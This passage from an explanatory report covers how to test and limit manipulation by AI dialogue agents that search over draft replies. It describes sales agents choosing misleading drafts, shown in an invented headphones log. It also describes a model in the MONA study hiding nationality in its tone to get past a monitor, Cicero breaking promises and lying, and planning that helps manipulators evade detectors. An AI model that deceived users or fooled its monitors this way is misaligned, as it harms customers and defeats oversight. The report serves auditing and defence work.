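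*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with either a neutral agent or one that had hidden incentives. Those who talked to the manipulative agents were more likely to move towards harmful options than those who talked to the neutral agent. If the neutral agent improves people's decisions, this difference includes both the harm from manipulation and the absence of the neutral agent's help. Comparing both with a group that has no conversation separates the two effects.

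*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses a design that a test of a search-based agent could copy. Each participant does ten tasks, some without a conversation, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to a more flattering one that differs only in its instructions. A tester could replace the flattering chatbot with one that selects its replies by search. Comparing each participant's results across conditions removes much of the noise, but someone who catches the agent misleading them in one task may distrust it in the next.

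### Why ratings are weak evidence

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much customers' ratings change once they learn how their decision turned out. In the study, 200 people shopped with help from one of two chatbots, both built on the same small Llama model. One chatbot learned from feedback that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, and the other from feedback they gave after seeing a simulated outcome of their decision.

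| Chatbot's training | Rating after the chat (1–5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Real value to the customer | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Real value is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. A tester who collected only the first rating would have found the two chatbots equally good.

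Ratings in ordinary use have a similar weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion got more thumbs-ups than average.

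People's sense of being manipulated is also a poor guide to whether an agent is manipulating them. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, only 14.6% of people noticed any bias, yet 40.7% chose a sponsored book. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used five kinds of manipulative tactic. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged flattery and excessive agreement 4.0% of the time and followed the associated recommendations 77.0% of the time. One type of live warning cut compliance from 71.7% to 53.7% without a corresponding rise in flagging. Because people often miss manipulation, the low manipulativeness rating of the charity planner GDP-ZERO is weak evidence that it does not manipulate.

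A more useful test is whether people would make the same choice after learning the hidden fact. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for $1, then explained the sponsorship and let them choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups and by an insignificant 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. But people tend to defend choices they have already made, so a small drop doesn't show that the agent wasn't manipulative. The fully informed group avoids this problem because its members knew about the sponsorship before they first chose.

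### How many conversations a test needs

Small changes in accuracy take a lot of data to detect. In the political experiments with Llama models, selection lowered the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

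independent claims. For a fall from 80% to 78%, this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) / 0.0004, or about 6,500 claims per group.

Claims in the same conversation aren't independent, because an agent that makes up one fact about a product may well make up another. With *m* claims per conversation and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the tester has to multiply the number of claims by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. For conversations with ten claims each, this gives:

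| Correlation between claims | Claims per group | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,500 | 650 |
| 0.05 | 9,400 | 940 |
| 0.1 | 12,400 | 1,240 |
| 0.3 | 24,100 | 2,410 |

At the $11 per rated conversation that the SimulatorArena researchers paid, two groups of 1,240 would cost about $27,000, before anyone checks the claims.

A smaller test can detect a large problem without ruling out a small one. For example, if a team checks 500 independent claims per group and finds no difference, it has ruled out only falls of more than about five points.

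Experiments that measure choices need fewer people because the effects are often larger. Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 people per group to detect a difference of ten points. The full test compares the effect of selection when the fact is hidden with its effect when the fact is disclosed. Each effect is a difference between two groups, so comparing them doubles the variance, and each of the four groups needs about 800 people, or 3,200 in all. A team with less money could begin with the situation where the agent would gain most from a misleading reply, and compare using a single draft with selecting from the largest *N* the team plans to use.

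### Reading a search log

An ordinary chatbot leaves a record of the replies it sent, and a search agent can also record the replies it rejected, each reply's score and the listener's predicted reaction. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing commercial chatbots is hard without their objectives, constraints and logs, so an auditor should ask the operator to save all of this information, along with the model versions.

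Here is an invented log of one turn. The customer asks whether the headphones are good on a noisy train, and according to the records, they let rumble through.

| Draft | Check against the records | Typical predicted reaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably not. Engine rumble comes through." | Accurate | "Thanks, I'll keep looking." | 0.11 |
| "Some commuters return them because of rumble. Is your train very loud?" | Accurate | "Very. I'd better try another pair." | 0.19 |
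| "They block out train noise." | False | "Perfect, how long does the battery last?" | 0.49 |
| "Lots of commuters buy them." | True but misleading | "Great, so they'll be fine on the train." | 0.52 |

The agent sends the last draft. An auditor who saw only that message would find a true statement. The log shows that the agent scored two accurate answers far lower. The predicted reaction also shows that the last draft scored well because it gave the simulated customer a false belief about trains.

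The auditor can test this explanation without recruiting anyone by telling the simulated customer about the rumble and rerunning the scoring. If the last draft then scores below the accurate ones, its lead depended on the customer not knowing about the rumble. If it still scores highest, the scoring model may simply give higher scores to short, cheerful replies.

A single turn is weak evidence because scores are noisy. Suppose an auditor collects one turn from each of 400 conversations, choosing turns where the agent had both accurate and misleading drafts. Misleading drafts make up 30% of the drafts but 55% of the replies sent. If selection ignored accuracy, about 30% of the replies sent would be misleading, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap. This test needs far less data than the comparison of claims because the effect is larger and each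 reply can be compared with the drafts rejected at the same point in the conversation. The person who labels the drafts shouldn't know their scores or which one the agent sent.

An auditor who checked drafts one at a time would miss the question about the journey because it contains no claim. For drafts like this, the auditor has to read the simulated conversations and count how often the rumble comes up after each draft. If the rumble comes up in most conversations that begin with other drafts but almost never after the question about the journey, the agent is succeeding by avoiding the subject.

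Even a complete log records only predicted reactions, and a real customer might see through the best-seller line or misunderstand an accurate reply. The log therefore complements the test with listeners but can't replace it.

### When every draft misleads

The log is much less informative if training has already taught the base model to mislead. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted an 8K television, and none of the three on offer was 8K. The model trained on immediate feedback said that two of them were. If an agent searched over drafts from such a model, the log might contain no accurate replies that the search had rejected. If misleading replies made up 90% of the drafts and 91% of the messages sent, an auditor who looked only at the effect of selection would find almost nothing wrong.

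The auditor must therefore report what share of the drafts are misleading and how selection changes that share. Running the same conversations through a version of the model that predates its sales training would show how much that training contributed. If the operator has no such version, the test with listeners can still reveal the harm, because customers of the single-draft agent would differ from the fully informed group.

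Some agents, like the counselling agent that learned from its best and worst replies, search only during training, so they produce no search log when deployed. The auditor can read their training examples in the same way, looking for pairs in which the preferred reply misleads and the rejected one doesn't.

### Automated detectors

A language model can do some of the work of reading thousands of conversations. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) tested a detector that first summarises what each speaker seems to want and then judges whether the assistant is manipulative. Simulated users asked for advice on eight kinds of decision, from lunch to moving abroad. One assistant in five had instructions to steer them towards a choice that went against their goals.

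The detector missed 73% of the manipulative assistants when it had to answer yes or no, but 20% when it gave a score from 0 to 10 and the researchers counted anything above a low threshold as manipulation. The best threshold was 2, which suggests that the detector often detected some evidence of manipulation, but not enough to answer yes.

The better detection came with more false alarms, which rose from 15 to 129 among 6,520 harmless conversations (0.2% to 2.0%) across the eight kinds of decision. Nearly half came from conversations about whether to report unethical behaviour at work, where honest advice may also mention frightening risks.

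If one assistant in five is manipulative, about 90% of the alarms from a detector with a 2% false alarm rate are correct. If only one conversation in a hundred were manipulative, the same detector would raise 0.8 correct alarms and about 2 false ones per hundred conversations, so around 70% of its alarms would be wrong. It could still help an auditor choose which conversations to read.

Pi and colleagues also told some manipulative assistants to plan their strategy before talking to the user. When assistants made one recommendation, simulated users accepted it 14.7% of the time if the assistant had planned and 2.1% of the time if it hadn't. With one more exchange, these rates were 35.8% and 5.6%. The assistants that planned also got lower manipulation scores in every scenario. They often began by agreeing with the user's goal and introduced their alternative gradually.

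These assistants wrote a plan and didn't search over replies, and no real people took part. Still, a search agent also chooses messages for their later effect, so a detector that does well on assistants without a plan may do worse on a search agent. A team should measure how often its detector misses manipulation in conversations from its own agent, with the number of drafts and look-ahead depth the team intends to use.

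### Google DeepMind's tests with people

The largest recent evaluation of manipulation tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal, such as moving people towards a risky investment fund. They also told it to use manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive in the other. A third group read cards with one-sided information instead of talking to the model.

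People gave their views before and after, then faced choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as investing a bonus of about a dollar or giving up part of their payment to try a supplement. The funds and supplements were fictional, and the researchers explained this afterwards. A team testing a sales agent could also use invented products, so that no participant ends up with a bad one.

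A language model checked the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other version. In these conversations, the two versions had similar effects on people's views and actions, and both had more effect than the cards on most measures. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's views in the intended direction. Counting tactics therefore can't replace measuring beliefs and choices. Counting would also miss much of what the headphones assistant does, since a friendly question about the journey uses none of the eight tactics.

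The model had the most influence in finance and the least in health. In health, people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their views than people who read the cards. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users, so some of the difference between subjects may come from the comparison group. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a shop that tests its agent on American customers learns little about how it will affect Indian ones.

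King (2026) says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind has published all the materials needed to repeat the studies. The company has also added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous capabilities.

The studies varied the model's instructions but not how it selected its replies. To adapt them to a search agent, a team could keep the version with a hidden goal and no manipulative instructions, and add a group that receives the best of 12 drafts. The team would also have to give the model a decisive fact that participants lack, since a hidden goal alone doesn't give it an information advantage.

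## Ways to limit the risk and what each one gives up

If tests show that an agent misleads people, its team can change what the agent optimises for, which drafts it may send, how hard and how far ahead it searches, or what each side knows. Each change has a drawback, usually fewer sales or more computation. The changes can all be compared against the one-product example, where the agent with 12 drafts misled customers in 46% of unsuitable cases, although only 5% of its drafts in those cases were misleading.

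### Changing the objective

The most direct change is to stop scoring replies by whether they lead to a sale. The agent can instead simulate an informed customer, who knows everything the agent knows, and score each reply by how likely the real customer is to make the same choice. The informed customer usually declines headphones that let in engine rumble, so a reply that sells them scores badly, and the shop loses the sales that depended on a misunderstanding.

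A shop that wants to keep a sales objective can subtract a penalty for false beliefs:

score = predicted chance of a sale − *λ* × predicted error about the rumble

The error runs from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. In the invented search log from the previous section, "Lots of commuters buy them" scored 0.52 and the better of the two accurate replies scored 0.19. If the first leaves an error of 0.8 and the second an error of 0.1, the accurate reply wins only when *λ* is above 0.33/0.7, or about 0.47. With *λ* at 0.3, the agent still chooses the first reply, as it would with no penalty for deception.

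Some evidence suggests that better objectives work in training. Liang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant on feedback given after simulated outcomes, and it left far fewer customers with regrets. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning over whole conversations to make a model less deceptive, and report a 77.6% reduction in deception compared with other instruction-tuned models. Neither team tested a search over replies.

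A penalty covers only the facts somebody thought to list, and it doesn't address pressure that leaves beliefs accurate. Scoring the informed choice has a different weakness, because the agent has to guess what the customer would want. Under the October 2026 text of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, a model may raise things the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made (quoted by TheZvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). An assistant that steered a customer away from headphones she knowingly wanted would break that rule.

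### Filtering the drafts

An accuracy filter checks each draft against the records before the scoring model sees it. Suppose the filter catches 90% of misleading drafts. Then 0.5% of all drafts in unsuitable cases are misleading and get through, and with 12 drafts the agent misleads the customer in

1 − 0.995^12

or about 6% of those cases. Sales fall from 62% to 34%, and the customer's average result rises from −0.02 to 0.26. All the lost sales were to customers the product didn't suit.

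This protection weakens as the agent writes more drafts. The rate is 22% with 50 drafts and 39% with 100. A filter that catches nine in ten misleading drafts lets the agent write about ten times as many drafts at the same risk.

The 6% also assumes that the mix of drafts stays the same. A filter that compares claims with the records will catch "They block out train noise", but it will pass the question about the journey. Drafts like that question become more common if a planner prompts its model to change the subject, or if the team trains the model on replies that passed the filter and sold well. If 3% of drafts mislead in ways the filter can't detect, the rate at 12 drafts is 31%.

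*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a model that checks it if that model also supplies the system's training signal. The team should therefore use the filter only to reject drafts, and not use its verdicts in training.

The agent also needs a fallback for when the filter rejects every draft. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler describes a text generator that keeps drawing samples until a classifier accepts one. This takes little extra computation if most drafts pass. But if the records don't cover the customer's question, a strict filter may reject every specific answer and accept only a vague one.

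### Searching less hard

The team can use fewer drafts, or have the agent choose at random among the best few. If the agent writes 12 drafts and sends one of the top four at random, no kind of reply can become more than three times as common as it was among the drafts. If 5% of drafts are misleading, then at most 15% of the replies sent will be. *Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2015) generalizes this limit. Picking at random from the top fraction *q* multiplies the frequency of any kind of output by at most 1/*q*, however many drafts there are.

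In the table, the gain is the average improvement in score over a single draft, in standard deviations, if scores follow a bell curve.

| What the agent sends | Misleading replies in unsuitable cases | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Its only draft | 5% | 0 |
| Best of 3 | 14% | 0.85 |
| Random pick from the top 4 of 12 | 15% | 1.02 |
| Best of 12, after the 90% filter | 6% | about 1.6 |
| Best of 12 | 46% | 1.63 |

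The random pick gains more than the best of 3 at about the same risk, but needs four times as many drafts. The filter does better than either if it really catches 90%, but the random pick limits misleading replies without anyone having to recognise them.

A softer version penalises replies that the base model considers unlikely. The agent then sends reply *r* with a probability proportional to

*p*(*r*) × e^(*S*(*r*)/*β*)

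where *p*(*r*) is the base model's probability, *S*(*r*) is the score, and a larger *β* keeps the agent closer to the base model. If misleading replies score 0.33 more than honest ones and *β* is also 0.33, their odds rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They would then make up about one reply in eight, compared with one in 20 among the drafts.

These limits all depend on an honest base model. If 26% of drafts are deceptive, the average rate Abdulhai and colleagues found, the random pick guarantees only that fewer than 78% of replies are deceptive. How much an operator gives up by searching less depends on the task. In the political experiments, selection made frontier models only 0.63 points more persuasive, so their operators would give up little.

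### Approving one message at a time

A short horizon takes away the credit a reply earns from what the agent will do later. The question about the journey scored highest only because of the evasion that followed it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that replaces this credit with an overseer's judgement. The agent learns to choose the *r* that maximises

*I*(*h*, *r*) + *A*(*h*, *r*)

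where *I* is the immediate reward and *A* is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to ask helpful questions, as long as the overseer can see why they help.

A reviewer with the returns records would probably approve the question about the journey, but would then reject praise for the ear pads as an answer to a question about noise. So the agent would have no reason to ask about the journey in order to avoid discussing noise later.

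In one of the paper's experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With the short horizon, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality no longer affected its decisions.

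The headphones case has a similar structure, but the experiment had only two steps and no listener, and it tested training rather than a search before each reply.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried computing the approval from rollouts, by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring the outcome, and the nationality trick came back. A search agent computes its look-ahead score in much the same way, so an operator who uses that score as the approval loses the protection. The approver has to judge whether the message seems like a good step, without relying on simulated results.

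This advice conflicts with that of Liang and colleagues, who based their feedback on simulated outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such feedback addresses flattery in a single message, but argue that it encourages misleading plans spread over several messages. A shop may face both problems. Outcome feedback would help with the best-seller line, and step-by-step approval would help with the question about the journey.

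Step-by-step approval doesn't protect against a single message that fools the approver. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method removes the agent's incentive to control later steps but not its incentive to influence the current approval. Step-by-step approval also gives up good plans that the approver can't understand. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant.

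Human approval is expensive too. At 20 seconds per message, a service that sends a million replies a day would need about 700 people working eight-hour shifts. A model can approve messages more cheaply but may be easier to fool. An operator could also let the agent optimise over a few steps and rely on approval beyond that. In a simple grid game, optimising over more steps tended to improve performance but made cheating more frequent. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend their method for current systems and would try better monitoring first.

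### Changing what each side knows

If the simulated listener has no access to the real customer's profile or purchase history, the agent can plan only for a generic customer. This makes it harder for the agent to single out vulnerable people, which the models trained by Williams and Carroll did. Political persuasion would become only slightly less effective, since personal data added only 0.43 points. A planner like UP-NRPA, which simulates a particular personality, would lose more.

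Customers also reveal things about themselves as they talk. If a customer mentions that she has just lost her job, a simulated listener that sees the conversation will react accordingly. The operator could remove such details from the simulation but leave them visible to the model that drafts the replies. The replies could still respond to her situation, but the agent wouldn't choose between them by predicting how someone who had just lost her job would react.

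The operator can also tell the customer more. If the shop's page displays the returns record beside the chat, the agent can no longer benefit from hiding it. The operator, not the agent, should choose what the page displays. If customers had proof of every relevant fact, sales in the one-product example would fall to 30%, the rate with an honest agent.

An opposing adviser can tell the listener what the agent left out, as Khan and colleagues' debates showed, but only if it has the same records as the agent. A shop has little reason to pay for an adviser that argues against its own sales, so the customer's own assistant may be a more realistic opponent. A notice stating the agent's objective costs less, but it made little difference in the e-book experiment.

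### Cicero and its promises

Meta's Cicero combined several of these limits in an agent that negotiated with real people. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private agreements and then move simultaneously, with nothing to bind them to what they said. Meta's researchers described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022). Cicero produced a message as follows:

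1. A planner predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play.
2. A language model wrote candidate messages based on the moves that Cicero planned for itself and expected from the recipient.
3. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical or didn't match the planned moves.
4. A value filter estimated how each remaining message would change the other players' moves, and removed those that would leave Cicero worse off.

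The search therefore chose moves, and the messages had to follow from them. The researchers tied the messages to Cicero's real plans because this made Cicero more honest and better at coordinating. It also meant that Cicero might tell a neighbour about an attack it was planning, which the value filter was meant to prevent. Expert players compared messages that passed this filter with messages it removed in 127 test situations, and 62% of the time they preferred the ones that passed. But a filter of this kind removes truthful messages because they would put the sender at a disadvantage, and the headphones assistant misleads its customer in the same way.

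Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points over 40 online games, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents, so the limits didn't stop it from playing well. Meta's researchers described its dialogue as largely honest and helpful.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2024), using records of the games. In one, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. In another, it played Austria and attacked Russia after the two had agreed not to fight. When its servers went down for ten minutes, it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

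The attack on Russia shows a gap in the design. The filters compared a message with Cicero's plan when it wrote the message, but Cicero planned again later, with no direct penalty for breaking an earlier promise, so a promise that was sincere when made could become false. The North Sea case is harder to explain as a change of plan, because the agreement with Germany came first. The girlfriend excuse had nothing to do with moves, so a check against planned moves couldn't catch it.

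A penalty for broken promises would close part of this gap. It would also cost Cicero points whenever another player exploited its loyalty.

### Whether to search at all

The limits above mostly keep the search and try to contain it. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022) argues that this is the wrong design. If an agent's only aim is a high mark from an evaluator, it will look for anything that raises the mark, including inputs that fool the evaluator.

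In one thought experiment, a boy cares only about choosing plans his mother would rate as hard-working and well-behaved. She has a crush on his gym teacher and, without realising it, rates plans slightly higher if they involve being near the gym. As the boy gets better at predicting her ratings, he spends more time at the gym and less on his work. A boy who cared about the work itself would have no reason to look for flaws in her ratings.

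They think a cleverer evaluator doesn't solve the problem, because judging a plan is no longer easier than making one when the planner knows how the evaluator works and aims to exploit it. They also doubt that choosing randomly among the top plans would help, because someone still has to choose the cut-off and the set of plans to draw from. Dialogue agents partly avoid this difficulty because they draw from a language model whose ordinary replies a team can inspect. In a follow-up essay, Turner extends the argument to agents that aim for approval, and approving one message at a time has the same weakness.

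Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, replied that people will generate several plans and pick the best because planning is useful. Nobody has a safe algorithm that can replace it, so the only approach he thought was close to working was to run a similar search with an objective that doesn't reward harmful plans. Refusing to search would be enough only if planning didn't help much, or if developers could persuade everyone else to refuse too.

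Turner answered that he doesn't object to planning itself, only to making the evaluator's verdict the goal. He also said he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks. The two therefore agree that a flawed evaluator is dangerous under strong search, but disagree about whether there is a practical way to avoid depending on one.

For a dialogue agent, much depends on how strong the search is. Turner and Baker accept that someone choosing between three research projects loses little from an occasional misjudgement. Choosing among twelve drafts is closer to that than to searching through every possible plan, though twelve were enough to do harm in the one-product example. Christiano's point applies most strongly where planning clearly improves results, as in negotiation, and less to an agent that persuades almost as well with its first draft.

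### Rules in force in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative and deceptive techniques since 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The ban covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that aim to materially distort people's behaviour or have that effect, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*.

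The words "or effect" mean that an operator who asked its search agent only for sales can't escape the ban just by showing that it never aimed to distort anyone's behaviour. But the technique must still be purposeful, and it is unclear whether sending the draft with the highest predicted sales would count as purposeful. The ban also requires likely significant harm, so an agent that used the same search to sell risky loans would be more likely to break the law than the headphones assistant.

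The European Commission approved draft guidelines on the ban in February 2025, and the final version dates from July 2025. The guidelines allow lawful persuasion, which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as persuasion that is transparent and respects individual autonomy. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required that users know when they are dealing with an AI system. This duty is separate from the ban and doesn't require that users know what the system is optimising for. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

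AI developers' safety frameworks concentrate on much larger harms. The exploratory threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. The company aims to test models with the extra computation and supporting software that others are likely to add, so a realistic test would include search over replies. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists harmful manipulation among the risks covered by a compliance framework the company published in December 2025.

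OpenAI took persuasion out of its main framework for severe risks in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the company will handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasons unconvincing and pointed out that the first version had a threshold for models able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising the framework again by August 2026, this time because of a model's hacking ability.

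A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, does list harmful manipulation, emphasizing influence operations and elections. It sets capability levels for cyberattacks and weapons but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Such monitoring could miss a shop's search, because a developer that sees only the drafts it generates may not know which one the shop sent or why.

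The Model Spec comes closer to covering everyday sales conversations. Under the October 2026 version, models should be honest and help users make their own decisions, although OpenAI acknowledges that current models don't fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Even if a model followed it in 95% of its drafts, a search that scores drafts for sales could still select one of the other 5%. The shop decides how many drafts to request and what to score them for, and the EU's ban applies to those who use a manipulative system as well as those who supply it.
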